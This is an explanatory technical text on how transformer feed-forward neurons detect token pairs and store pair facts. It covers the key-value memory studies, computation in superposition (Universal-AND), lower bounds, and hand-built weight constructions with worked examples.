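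Removing the trigger is useful once the neuron has recognised the pair, because the embedding of "Jordan" is still in the stream and, in a model with a shared table, raises the logit of "Jordan" as the next token. With an activation of 0.5 and a coefficient of −2 on that embedding, the neuron's output cancels it exactly. Some neurons in Meta's OPT models suppress their triggers in this way. In a model with separate tables, the same cancellation may not show up in the projection.

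### The key-value memory papers

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) introduced this way of reading trained neurons in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Their model had 16 layers of 4,096 neurons and was trained on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They sampled 10 neurons per layer, found the 25 training passages that activated each one most, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns that occurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as a shared last word.

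To test the output side, the team took the passage that activated each neuron most and checked whether its next word was also the top word in the neuron's projection. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 on, the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. Some neurons matched much more often. For one neuron in layer 15, the top word was "part", which was also the next word in 92% of the 50 passages that activated it most, including one that ended "owing in large part".

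A match rate of 3.5% is far above chance, but more than 96% of neurons failed the test even in the best layers. The test is strict because it compares one top word with one next word. The early layers may also represent tokens differently from the final layer, which would make the unembedding matrix unsuitable for interpreting them. Geva and colleagues called it naive to assume that all layers share one space.

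Single neurons usually did not determine a layer's output either. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top word for the layer's summed output was not the top word for any of its neurons. When a neuron's top word did match the layer's, it was often a common word such as "the" or "of".

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) used a looser test in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They projected the output weights of 160 neurons from the same Wikipedia model and 120 from GPT-2 onto the vocabulary, then asked graduate students to find themes shared by at least four of each neuron's top 30 tokens. One GPT-2 neuron promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda".

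| Tokens that fitted a theme | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real output weights | 55.1% | 37% |
| Random vectors with the same mean and spread | 22.7% | 16% |

The random vectors are an important control because people find themes even in noise. A plausible list of top tokens is therefore weak evidence about any one neuron.

The 2022 paper also tested whether neurons make a prediction mainly by raising the right token or by lowering the wrong ones, using the 10 neurons with the largest outputs in a layer of a 24-layer GPT-2. When a token rose to first place and stayed there, the highest score it received from a single neuron averaged 8.5 and the lowest averaged −4.9. When a token lost first place, these averages were 4.0 and −3.6, and the mean effect of the 10 neurons on it was close to zero. Tokens seem to lose first place mostly because the layer raises other tokens above them.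 The last few layers are an exception, where some neurons give the leading token strongly negative scores.

An intervention also showed that, for at least some neurons, the projection describes a real effect of the weights. Geva and colleagues picked 10 GPT-2 neurons whose projections contained words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at 3. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3.

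These were small models, but researchers still use the method. Benz and colleagues' tool lists the ten most active neurons in each layer and the tokens each one promotes. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Ye, Suzuki and colleagues found that neurons in newer models such as Llama-3.1 are about as interpretable as learned features.

### When the projection misleads

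Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, measured how many neurons a projection can describe. They trained three copies of a 405-million-parameter model with GELU neurons on educational web text. For every neuron, they recorded what activated it and how it affected the logits and the neurons in later blocks. They counted an effect on the logits as substantial if it exceeded a quarter of the gap between the top two tokens.

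About one neuron in twelve passed, and five in six of those were in the last quarter of the network. Seven in ten neurons moved the logits by less than the cutoff and instead affected neurons in later blocks. A stricter or looser cutoff would change these shares, but for most neurons in this model, the list of promoted tokens is a poor guide to the neuron's function. A neuron in an early layer could detect its pair perfectly even if its list were meaningless.

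Later blocks can also cancel what a neuron writes, so Oh and colleagues compared projections with the effect of removing the neuron altogether.

When a gated neuron's activation is negative, it promotes the tokens at the bottom of the list instead of those at the top. To interpret the OLMo-7B neuron for "again" in the previous section correctly, we therefore need to know the signs of its two inputs.

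Other neurons act through the final normalisation. So-called entropy neurons write mostly in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero, so they have little direct effect on any token's logit. But they increase the norm of the residual stream, and normalisation then shrinks everything else in it. If the norm doubles, every logit halves, and odds of 55 to 1 drop to about 7 to 1, so the model becomes less certain.

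### How output weights relate to input weights

The designer of a hand-built detector can choose its output weights freely. The "Michael Jordan" neuron has input weights m + j, and output weights toward "basketball" are at right angles to them. If the neuron also removes the two tokens from the stream, its output weights become 8u − 2(m + j), where u is the "basketball" direction with length 1. The cosine similarity between input and output weights, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, is then −1/3. A neuron that wrote m + j back into the stream would have a cosine similarity of 1 and would strengthen what it had detected.

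In trained models, some neurons strengthen what they detect and others weaken it. Gerstner and Schütze compared input and output weights in 12 models and found that strengthening neurons dominate the early-middle layers, while later layers tend more towards weakening neurons. They argue that the early strengthening neurons fill out the representation of a concept as a first step in recalling facts about it. Gerstner and others followed this up in *Weakening Neurons* (2026). According to Oh and colleagues, that paper sorts gated neurons into strengthening and weakening ones and compares them with mismatched pairs of input and output weights.

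In Oh and colleagues' own GELU models, most neurons weakened the signal that activated them. The researchers took the direction in the stream that most increases a neuron's activation, averaged over sample texts, and checked whether the neuron's output weights pointed with or against it. The weights pointed against it for 83.2% of neurons, compared with half before training, and for 98.5% of the 16 most strongly coupled neurons in each block. Many of the other neurons are only slightly opposed, since a small minority of each block's 4,096 neurons accounted for half of the total squared coupling.

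Training seems to favour this pairing. When Oh and colleagues shuffled the output weights among the neurons of a partly trained model and resumed training, each neuron's output weights moved back towards those originally paired with its input weights, while the input weights barely changed. However, if the shuffle was early enough, the loss recovered fully when the output weights were only about halfway back, so the model did not need that exact pairing. Models trained on the same tokens in random order did not develop the strong opposition. Oh and colleagues leave open why training favours it.

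Gated models appear to contradict this result. In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) examined ten of them, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They found that 53% to 91% of middle-layer neurons had output weights that pointed along their linear input weights so, judging by the weights alone, most of these neurons strengthen what they detect.

A neuron's effect depends on its activation as well as its weights. Between 62% and 83% of gates had a pre-activation of zero or below, and SiLU and GELU turn negative inputs into small negative outputs. Suppose a SiLU neuron's output weights equal its linear input weights and its linear reading is 1. It adds 0.73 of the direction it detected when its gate pre-activation is 1, and subtracts 0.27 when the pre-activation is −1. Because most gates are closed at any moment, these small subtractions add up. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found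 that the next gated layer removes, on average, between 15% and 46% of a direction that a layer has written. The effect varies widely across directions, and the next layer amplifies between a fifth and a third of them.

They tested the explanation by continuing to train Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of its activation function. Before this, neighbouring layers' outputs partly opposed each other, with an average cosine of −0.184. Afterwards the average was +0.021, compared with −0.170 in a copy that kept its activation function. The change increased prediction loss by 0.165 nats. Models without gates, such as GPT-2 and Pythia, reduce what they read through active neurons whose output weights oppose it, which fits what Oh and colleagues found in the models they studied.

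A feature that one layer writes for another therefore fades between them. Oh and colleagues estimate that a contribution keeps about three fifths of its expected strength after four blocks and a fifth after twelve. If the "New York" feature faded like that, the "New York Times" neuron would reach 1.6 after four blocks, just above its threshold of 1.5. After twelve, it would reach only 1.2 and would not fire. The neuron that writes the "New York" feature would need output weights about five times as large for the feature to be at full strength after twelve blocks.

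## Detecting more pairs than there are neurons

A layer with one neuron per pair needs m(m − 1)/2 neurons for m inputs, so its size grows with the square of the number of inputs. It needs 4,950 neurons for 100 inputs and about 50 million for 10,000. Pairs can share neurons if each pair uses several of them and no two pairs use exactly the same set. Sharing reduces the number of neurons needed, but the detector for one pair then also responds a little to others.

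### The Universal-AND problem

Adler and Shavit, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, credit Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni (2024) with introducing the standard version of this problem, now known as Universal-AND. A layer receives m inputs, each 0 or 1, and at most s of them are 1 at once. For every pair of inputs, some weighted sum of the layer's activations, called a readout, must be within a small error ε of the pair's AND. The aim is to use as few neurons as possible.

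The inputs could be facts such as "previous token is Michael" and "current token is Jordan", in which case exactly two are active at any position. This problem doesn't count the computation needed for the readouts, because no part of a model has to compute all of them. A later neuron or the unembedding can use whichever ones it needs.

### Random subsets

The solution in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* uses chance to decide which neurons a pair gets:

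1. For each neuron, include each input with probability p, independently of the others.
2. Give the neuron a weight of 1 on every input in its subset, a weight of 0 on the rest and a bias of −1. It now fires whenever at least two inputs in its subset are active.
3. To read out a pair, average the activations of all neurons whose subsets contain both members.

With p = 0.2 and 2,500 neurons, a neuron contains both members of a given pair with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so each pair gets about 100 neurons.

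Suppose only "Michael" and "Jordan" are active. Every neuron that contains both has an activation of 2 − 1 = 1, and all others output 0. The readout for "Michael Jordan" averages only neurons that contain both, so it is exactly 1. The readout for "Michael Smith" averages neurons that contain "Michael" and "Smith", and about one in five of these also contains "Jordan", so it is about 0.2. Neurons for "Tim Duncan" contain both "Michael" and "Jordan" only by chance, so their average is about 0.04.

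Each neuron here is a poor detector of any particular pair. With 100 inputs, a typical subset has 20 members, and the neuron fires on any of their 190 pairs. Averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both "Michael" and "Jordan" detects that pair well because those neurons have nothing else systematically in common.

With 100 neurons per pair, the readouts of half-matches vary from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about 0.04. Of the 4,950 pairs, 196 share one member with the active pair, and the highest readout among them will typically be around 0.3. A threshold of 0.6 would still separate them all from the active pair.

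### When sharing pays

A smaller p reduces the error. At p = 0.05, the readout is about 0.05 for half-matches and 0.0025 for unrelated pairs. But each neuron contains a given pair with a probability of only 0.0025, so it takes 40,000 neurons for each pair to appear in an average of 100.

This method is not worthwhile for 100 inputs, because using one neuron per pair would take only 4,950 neurons and make no errors. The version with 2,500 neurons uses about half that many. For 10,000 inputs, 40,000 neurons is less than a thousandth of the 50 million needed with one neuron per pair. The break-even point for p = 0.05 is 284 inputs.

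The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of sharing, because more inputs require more neurons per pair. Each readout is an average over n neurons, and the chance that it misses its expected value by some fixed amount falls exponentially with n. The required n therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of cases that could go wrong. With 100 inputs, there are about a million ways to choose an active pair and a half-match that might be mistaken for it, and with 10,000 inputs there are about a trillion. The logarithm of a trillion is twice that of a million, so 10,000 inputs need about twice as many neurons per pair for the same guarantee.

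In theory, sharing neurons greatly reduces the number needed for a full vocabulary. Svete and Cotterell's construction needs 2.5 billion neurons for the ordered pairs of 50,000 tokens, while the shared version can use 5,000. With that many neurons and p = 0.2, a Chernoff bound (a standard limit on how often averages stray far from their expected value) guarantees a less than 0.1% chance that even one half-match gives a readout of 0.5 or more. But the shared layer needs 100,000 separate input entries, one for each possible previous token and one for each possible current token, which is far more than the residual stream of a typical model has.

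### More than two active inputs

Attention can bring in several earlier tokens, and features other than tokens may be active too. The next table gives the expected readouts for p = 0.2 when s inputs are active.

| Active inputs | Both members active | One member active | Neither active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.11 |

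The gap between a full match and a half-match is always 1 − p, or 0.8. A suitable constant in the readout is therefore enough to separate them when the number of active inputs is fixed. No fixed threshold works when that number varies, because a half-match with ten active inputs gives 1.8, while a full match with two gives only 1.0.

A better readout can subtract the predictable part of the error. Sort the neurons into four classes, according to whether their subsets contain both members of the pair, only the first, only the second or neither. Then average the activations within each class and compute

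both − first only − second only + neither

This is the formula for non-linear excess, applied to classes of neurons instead of classes of inputs. With "Michael" and "Jordan" active, the "Michael Smith" readout gets 0.2 from neurons that contain both "Michael" and "Smith", and 0.2 from those that contain only "Michael". The two cancel, and the other classes contribute nothing. For "Tim Duncan", all four classes average 0.04 and cancel as well, leaving only random variation.

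The cancellation holds on average for any number of active inputs, but the response to the right pair shrinks as that number grows. With s active inputs, the response is (1 − p)ˢ⁻², which is 1 for two inputs and 0.51 for five. The method therefore still needs sparse inputs.

### How the number of neurons grows

Hänni and colleagues prove that if s is fixed and every input has its own entry, the number of neurons needs to grow only in proportion to

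(log m)⁸ / ε²

Setting p = (log m)² / √d, where d is the number of neurons, gives each pair about (log m)⁴ neurons. For very large m, (log m)⁴ is much smaller than the number of pairs.

The formula is of little use for layers of ordinary size. With m = 10,000 inputs, ε = 0.25, natural logarithms and a constant factor of 1, it gives about 830 million neurons, which is more than the number of pairs. The two numbers are equal at around 100,000 inputs. The worked example did much better because the proof uses loose bounds and also covers more than two active inputs.

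The residual stream usually has to hold more features than it has entries, which is called superposition. The features' directions are then only nearly at right angles to each other. A neuron reads a subset of features by using the sum of their directions as its input weights. An active feature outside the subset also contributes a little to the pre-activation, because its direction overlaps slightly with each direction in the sum.

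A rough estimate shows how many features this allows. Random directions in a stream with d entries overlap by about 1/√d, with random signs. A neuron reads about pm features, so the unwanted contribution from one active feature is about √(pm/d), which is small only if pm is well below d. With p around 1/√d, the limit is m ≈ d¹·⁵. Ignoring logarithmic factors, that is about 21,000 features for a stream and layer of width 768.

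For this case, Hänni and colleagues give m^(2/3) neurons in their abstract and √m/ε² in their theorem for a single layer, again leaving out logarithmic factors. For 10,000 features and ignoring ε, these come to about 460 and 100 neurons. The rough estimate agrees with the figure in the abstract.

The signs of the overlaps are random only if the directions are random. Once the weights are fixed, the same combination of features produces the same error every time. ReLU outputs are also never negative, so pair features that share neurons in one layer tend to overlap positively in the next. Errors that add up this way could make a neuron fire wrongly even if the average error is small.

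For networks with many layers, Hänni and colleagues insert an error-correction layer after each layer that computes ANDs, to reduce the interference in slightly wrong feature values. A circuit of yes-or-no operations with L steps then needs 2L layers of width about m^(2/3)s². The guarantee covers all but a negligible fraction of inputs, provided few features are active at every step.

### Random weights also work

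A layer with completely random weights can also solve Universal-AND. Hänni and colleagues prove this for neurons with normally distributed weights and no bias. For each pair, their readout adds the activations of neurons where the two inputs' weights have the same sign, subtracts the activations of neurons where the signs differ, and rescales the result.

Suppose the weights have a standard deviation of 1 and no inputs other than these two are active. When both are active, the average activation is 0.80 if the signs agree, because the weights reinforce each other, and 0.33 if they differ, because the weights partly cancel. When only one input is active, both groups average 0.40. The difference between the groups is therefore 0.47 when both inputs are active and 0 when only one is, so dividing it by 0.47 gives the AND.

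Researchers often interpret trained models by fitting a linear probe, a readout trained to recover some property from a model's activations. A probe for a token pair could succeed even if the pair played no role in the model's training, because the layer mixes its inputs non-linearly. Hänni and colleagues therefore warn that a successful probe may not be strong evidence that the model uses the property it recovers.

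Neurons that multiply can do this more neatly. Suppose a gated layer has no activation function, and every gate weight and linear weight is randomly +1 or −1. We can estimate the product of two inputs by multiplying each neuron's output by its gate weight on the first input and its linear weight on the second, then averaging over all neurons. The expected result is exactly that product, which is the AND of the two inputs when each is 0 or 1. With two active inputs, the random error has a standard deviation of at most 2/√d for d neurons, or 0.04 for 2,500 neurons. A real SwiGLU layer only approximates this, because it applies SiLU, a nonlinear function, to the gate value.

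### A lower bound

Universal-AND always requires computing the AND of every pair of inputs. A trained model would more likely compute only certain pairs, and its weights would then have to store which ones. Adler and Shavit use this storage requirement to derive a minimum network size.

They argue by counting possible selections. Suppose a network must compute 1,000 of the 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs and output them in a given order. There are about 2¹²¹⁰⁰ ways to choose and order the pairs. Each requires different parameters, so the parameters must hold at least 12,100 bits, or about 12 per pair. At 8 bits per weight, that takes about 1,500 weights. A single square matrix with that many weights connects at least 39 neurons to 39 others.

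In general, computing m′ pairs takes at least on the order of m′ log m′ bits of parameters. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the weight matrices are n by n, the number of neurons n must be at least on the order of

√(m′ log m′)

The bound applies to any activation function and holds even when only two inputs are active. A version of it also covers networks that make some errors. The bound implies that n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. A network can store many more features than it can compute, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

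The construction with separate inputs needs fewer neurons than this bound seems to allow because its weight matrices are not n by n. With 100,000 inputs and 5,000 neurons, the input matrix alone has 500 million weights, and the readouts have many more. Adler and Shavit require inputs, neurons and outputs all to be in superposition, which is closer to a real model.

They also give a construction that comes close to the bound. It uses on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons, makes no errors and has a fixed number of layers. The number of active inputs must be small, because allowing v active inputs multiplies the number of neurons by about v2ᵛ log m. The v2ᵛ part alone is 8 for two active inputs and 10,240 for ten.

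### Giving each pair a code

When the pairs are known in advance, the designer can give each pair a code, which is a set of neurons that both members connect to, instead of relying on accidental overlaps between random subsets.

Four neurons are enough for six names if each name gets a different two of the four:

| Name | Code |
|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1, 2 |
| Tim Duncan | 1, 3 |
| Larry Bird | 1, 4 |
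| Magic Johnson | 2, 3 |
| Kobe Bryant | 2, 4 |
| Stephen Curry | 3, 4 |

Each token of a name has a weight of 1 on both of the name's neurons, and every neuron has a bias of −1. "Michael Jordan" activates neurons 1 and 2, so the sum over its code is 2. "Michael Duncan" activates only neuron 1, the only neuron the two codes share, so no code's sum exceeds 1. "Michael Curry" activates no neurons. A threshold of 1.5 on each sum therefore identifies all six names and rejects every crossed one.

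Longer codes need fewer neurons but reduce the margin. Ten neurons have 252 different subsets of five, but two of those subsets can share four neurons, so a crossed name could reach 4 when the correct name reaches 5.

A token that belongs to several pairs can make the layer detect a pair that isn't there. Suppose we replace "Stephen Curry" with "Michael Phelps" and assign it the same neurons, 3 and 4. "Michael" now connects to all four neurons, so "Michael Duncan" activates neurons 1 and 3, the full code for "Tim Duncan".

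Adler and Shavit define an input's feature influence as the number of outputs it affects. Their construction splits the pairs by influence and treats each group differently. The code-based method is for inputs that affect at most m′^(1/4) outputs, where m′ is the number of pairs, so the limit is 10 outputs for 10,000 pairs. They believe most real cases fall into this group, although common tokens such as "the" surely occur in many more pairs.

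In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) look for codes of this kind in trained networks. They sort weights and biases by sign and look for combinatorial patterns in the result, instead of studying directions in activation space. A feature's channel is the set of neurons that carries it, and channels interfere where they share neurons. With this method, they fully explain several small networks trained by gradient descent, though so far they have studied only yes-or-no functions.

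### Does training find such solutions?

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks directly on Universal-AND. Most runs used 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, with exactly three inputs active at a time and a separate output for each pair. Since nearly all pairs are inactive at any moment, Newgas weighted the errors so that the three groups of pairs, those with zero, one and two active inputs, counted equally.

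The networks solved the task, but without sparse subsets. Every neuron read every input, and its weights took only two values. Typical values were 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no apparent pattern. For a given pair, the neurons again fall into four classes. With a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs active, their activations are:

| Active members | Both weights 0.1 | First 0.1, second −0.25 | First −0.25, second 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
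|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two outer columns, subtracting the two middle ones and multiplying by 4 gives 1 in the last row and 0 in the others. The trained readout weights closely matched this combination, which has the same signs as the corrected readout for random subsets.

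The networks spread each pair over all their neurons even with 4,950 neurons, enough to give every pair its own. Newgas offers two explanations. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small weights over a few large ones. Dense weights also let the readout average over more neurons, though each neuron is noisier. By Newgas's estimate, the variance of the readout is proportional to s²/d for dense weights and to s/(√d (log m)²) for sparse ones, so dense weights give the lower variance when few inputs are active.

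That comparison holds for very large networks and does not establish what happened in these networks. With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the sparse construction's formula gives p = 0.67, so its subsets would not be sparse either. Newgas also describes the estimate as approximate and unproven.

Training the first layer may not have mattered much. When Newgas froze it at random values and trained only the readout, a similar pattern of readout weights appeared, as expected from the theorem on random weights. Training the first layer improved the loss by only a constant factor. With ten or more active inputs, the networks began to use simpler solutions, such as adding 0.4 for each active member of a pair, which does not compute an AND.

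A separate dispute concerns compressed computation, a task without pairs that Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025. A network with 50 neurons receives 100 numbers, most of them zero, and has to apply ReLU to each one. The obvious strategy is to handle 50 of the numbers perfectly and ignore the others. The trained network had a lower error than this strategy would give and treated all 100 numbers alike, so it seemed to compute more non-linear functions than it had neurons.

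Bhagat and colleagues (2025) argued in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* that the advantage came from a flaw in the task. The network embedded its inputs in random directions that were not exactly perpendicular, so a little of each input leaked into the outputs for the others. The feed-forward layer could lower its error by correcting this leakage, which is a linear operation. When Bhagat and colleagues varied the leakage, the advantage grew and shrank with it, and it vanished when there was no leakage. A network trained with leakage also lost its advantage as soon as they moved it to a version of the task without leakage.

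This refuted the example but did not show that training can never find shared solutions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the leakage and changed how training measures error. With the usual squared error, their network handled half of the 100 inputs and ignored the rest. When they used the fourth power of the error instead, it handled all of them about equally well.

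Raising errors to a higher power in the loss favors sharing neurons over ignoring half the inputs. Ignoring half the inputs gives an error of e on 50 outputs and 0 on the other 50, while sharing neurons gives a smaller error on all 100. Under squared error, sharing is better only if its error is below 0.71e. That threshold rises to 0.84e under the fourth power, because large errors count for more.

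Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that their network gives each input a code of five to seven neurons. The output weights approximately invert the input weights, so they recover each input from the neurons in its code. When the researchers rebuilt the network from its codes and three numbers (the weight inside a code, the weight outside it and the scale of the output), its loss was about 1.1 times the original. Codes designed by hand gave a loss 1.1 to 1.2 times the original. This is good evidence that training can produce shared codes, but the network encoded single inputs rather than pairs, and language models do not use its training objective.

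Evidence from language models is less direct. Hänni and colleagues cite earlier work on GPT-2 small in which slightly changing the activations barely altered the output. They call this weak evidence for error correction, in which later layers remove small errors. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites newer experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who disturbed the activations of large language models and found signs that the models correct errors in specific features. Error correction would help a model that computes in superposition, but these experiments do not show which token pairs, if any, the models detect that way.

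## Writing a table of pair facts into a ReLU layer by hand

A layer that detects pairs must also produce the right output for each one, and that output is often arbitrary. Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone suggests basketball. In July 2026, the interpretability researchers Linda Linsefors and Lucius Bushnaq posed the challenge of writing down weights that make a small network store a random table of pair facts, without training it. They argued that anyone who understands how trained networks store such facts should be able to store about as many by hand.

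Each fact in the table maps an ordered pair of tokens to one label. A program lists every ordered pair, shuffles the list, keeps the requested number of pairs and assigns labels to them as evenly as possible. Because the labels are random, they can't be predicted from other facts, so a network can only memorise them. The network's score is the size of the largest table for which it gives the right label the highest logit on every fact. A looser version requires this for only 90% of the facts.

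Entrants may use formulas, greedy algorithms and combinatorial designs, and may try different settings. They may not use gradient descent, which normally trains a network by gradually reducing its error, or any other general-purpose optimiser. Linsefors and Bushnaq want a method that explains how the network stores the facts, and an optimiser would find weights without showing how they store them.

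### Which parts of a transformer matter

Linsefors and Bushnaq first trained a one-layer transformer on the task with every combination of its parts switched on or off. The full version has one attention head, a feed-forward layer at the second token, a residual connection around each, and normalisation in three places. For each version, they searched for the largest table it could learn completely. At each step of the search, they trained 11 copies from different starting weights and counted the step as a success if any copy got every fact right. With 32 input tokens, a table could have at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 facts.

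The feed-forward layer made the largest difference by far. The ranges below cover all combinations of the other settings, apart from one outlier.

| Change | Effect on the number of facts learned |
|---|---|
| Adding the feed-forward layer | +60% to +373% |
| Adding normalisation, without a feed-forward layer | +79% to +174% |
| Adding normalisation, with a feed-forward layer | +2.2% to +42% |
| Adding a residual connection around the feed-forward layer | −0.7% to +34% |
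| Adding biases to the feed-forward layer | −5.1% to +22% |
| Using GELU instead of ReLU | −0.2% to +13% |

Some of the best versions learned all 1,024 facts, so the low ends of these ranges may understate the benefit.

With neither a feed-forward layer nor normalisation, the networks still learned about 208 facts. A purely additive model can memorise a small random table because few facts in such a table form the crossed patterns that addition cannot reproduce.

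Linsefors and Bushnaq found that this task doesn't require attention. They compared networks with a normal attention head, with a head that always spreads its weight equally, and with no attention. The network without attention has a separate embedding table for each of the two positions and adds the two vectors. Among networks with a feed-forward layer or normalisation, those without attention learned 74 to 176 more facts than those with equal attention, which learned 46 to 222 more than those with normal attention. A normal head can do everything that an equal one can, so its lower score must come from difficulties in training. In this task, attention seems to do nothing useful beyond adding the first token's vector to the second's, as in the hand calculations with e(B) + M e(A).

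These experiments measure what training can find, which may be less than what a network could store. It was clearly less for the outlier, the networks with ReLU and normalisation but no biases and no residual connection around the feed-forward layer. These did almost as badly as networks without that layer, and Linsefors and Bushnaq could not explain why. A commenter then took a network without normalisation that had learned 672 facts and copied its weights into the problem architecture. The copy still got all 672 right, although training in that architecture had reached only 504. This worked because normalisation in this architecture only rescales all the logits together, which leaves their order unchanged.

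The commenter's partial explanation is that some facts leave every neuron inactive during training. The layer then outputs zero, all labels get the same logit, and the gradient that would correct the fact vanishes. Adding a bias after the layer raised the count to the maximum of 1,024.

For the challenge, Linsefors and Bushnaq kept only the two embedding tables, the ReLU neurons and the unembedding. After merging neighbouring matrices, each token simply has one weight per neuron for each position:

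activationᵢ = ReLU(pᵢ(first token) + qᵢ(second token))

logit of label l = Σᵢ uₗᵢ × activationᵢ

There is no bias, normalisation or residual connection. In training, this version stores about as many facts as the full transformer.

### One neuron more than there are tokens

If the layer has one neuron more than the vocabulary has tokens, it can store every possible fact. Bushnaq's construction for this case gives each token a selector neuron and keeps the extra neuron always on:

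1. As the first token, a token has a weight of 0 on its own selector and −K on all the others, where K is at least the number of labels.
2. As the second token, a token has a different weight on each selector. Its weight on the selector of token A is the label for "A followed by this token", plus 1.
3. The extra neuron has an activation of 1 on every input. For example, every first token can have a weight of 1 on it and every second token a weight of 0.

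The first token therefore silences every selector except its own, and the second token sets that selector's activation to the label plus 1. Without the added 1, label 0 would give an activation of 0, the same as a silenced selector.

Take three tokens, three labels and the following table.

| First token | Then A | Then B | Then C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0 |

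As the second token, B has weights of 3, 1 and 3 on the selectors for A, B and C. Each weight is the corresponding label in B's column plus 1. For "A B", the first token adds 0, −3 and −3, so the pre-activations are 3, −2 and 0. After ReLU, only the selector for A is active, with a value of 3. For "B B", the pre-activations are 0, 1 and 0, so only the selector for B is active, with a value of 1.

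The output weights now have to turn an activation a into the label a − 1. A suitable score for label l would be −(a − (l + 1))², which is zero for the right label and negative for all others. The output weights can only multiply activations and add them up, so they cannot square anything. But the square expands to

−a² + 2(l + 1)a − (l + 1)²

and the term −a² is the same for every label, so dropping it does not change which label wins. This leaves

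score of label l = 2(l + 1)a − (l + 1)²

Each selector needs an output weight of 2(l + 1) for label l, and the always-on neuron needs −(l + 1)². The scores for the example are:

| Activation | Label 0 | Label 1 | Label 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1** | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | 3 | **4** | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | **9** |

The right label always leads by at least 1. Multiplying all the output weights by 10 increases the lead to at least 10, so the model assigns almost all the probability to the right label.

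In this table, "A A" and "B B" have label 0, while "A B" and "B A" have label 2. The layer can store this crossed pattern because pairs that start with A and pairs that start with B use different selectors. All selectors have the same output weight, so the output weights hold no information about particular facts. The whole table is stored in the second token's weights, one fact per weight.

The construction's weakness is that it encodes the label in how strongly a neuron fires. The activation must be within 0.5 of its correct value, however many labels there are. With 1,000 labels, activations run up to 1,000, so the largest must be accurate to about 0.05%. Only two neurons are active for each fact, and Linsefors and Bushnaq doubt that training would produce anything like this construction.

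A commenter suggested applying the same idea to a smaller layer by giving selectors to only some of the tokens. With 32 tokens and 16 neurons, 15 selectors would cover 15 × 32 = 480 of the 1,024 possible pairs. But in a random table, about half the facts start with one of the other 17 tokens. No selector is active for those facts, so the always-on neuron gives them all label 0. The commenter acknowledged that the number of covered pairs is probably the wrong measure, since the network has to store whatever table it is given.

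### Fewer neurons than tokens

The challenge is about layers with fewer neurons than tokens, as in language models. Linsefors's method assigns each label a set of neurons, and these sets can overlap.

Ideally, a label's neurons would fire on that label's facts and nothing else, but crossed patterns usually make this impossible. A weaker requirement is that all of a label's neurons fire on its facts, while some other neurons may fire too. But because activations vary in strength, a wrong label with only some of its neurons active can still get a higher total than the right one.

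Linsefors avoids this by reversing the signal, so that a label's neurons are all silent on its own facts. Unlike active neurons, silent ReLU neurons do not differ in strength. The weights come from these steps:

1. Assign the same number of neurons, S, to each label. Spread the labels evenly over the neurons, and let any two labels share as few neurons as possible.
2. For each neuron, list all the facts whose labels use it. The neuron has to be silent on these.
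3. Give a weight of −1 to the tokens that occur most often in first place in the list, and do the same for second place. A setting controls how many tokens get −1.
4. If neither token of a listed fact has a weight of −1, give both of them 0.
5. Give all remaining tokens a weight of 1.
6. Set the neuron's output weight to −2 for the labels that use it and 0 for all others.

The two weights for a listed fact are either −1 and something no larger than 1, or both 0, so their sum is at most zero and the ReLU outputs zero. The right label therefore always has a logit of exactly zero, the highest possible. A wrong label can match it only if all of its neurons also output zero. Starting with the most frequent tokens lets a few weights of −1 cover many facts, which leaves more weights of 1 to make the neuron fire on other pairs.

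Here is a table with six tokens and two labels.

| First token | Then Jordan | Then Duncan | Then Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tim | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Larry | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Label 0 uses neurons 1 and 2, and label 1 uses neurons 3 and 4. Neuron 1 must output zero on "Michael Jordan", "Tim Duncan", "Larry Jordan" and "Larry Duncan". Weights of −1 on "Tim", "Larry" and "Jordan" ensure this. Neuron 2 must output zero on the same four names, but it can use weights of −1 on "Michael", "Larry" and "Duncan" instead.

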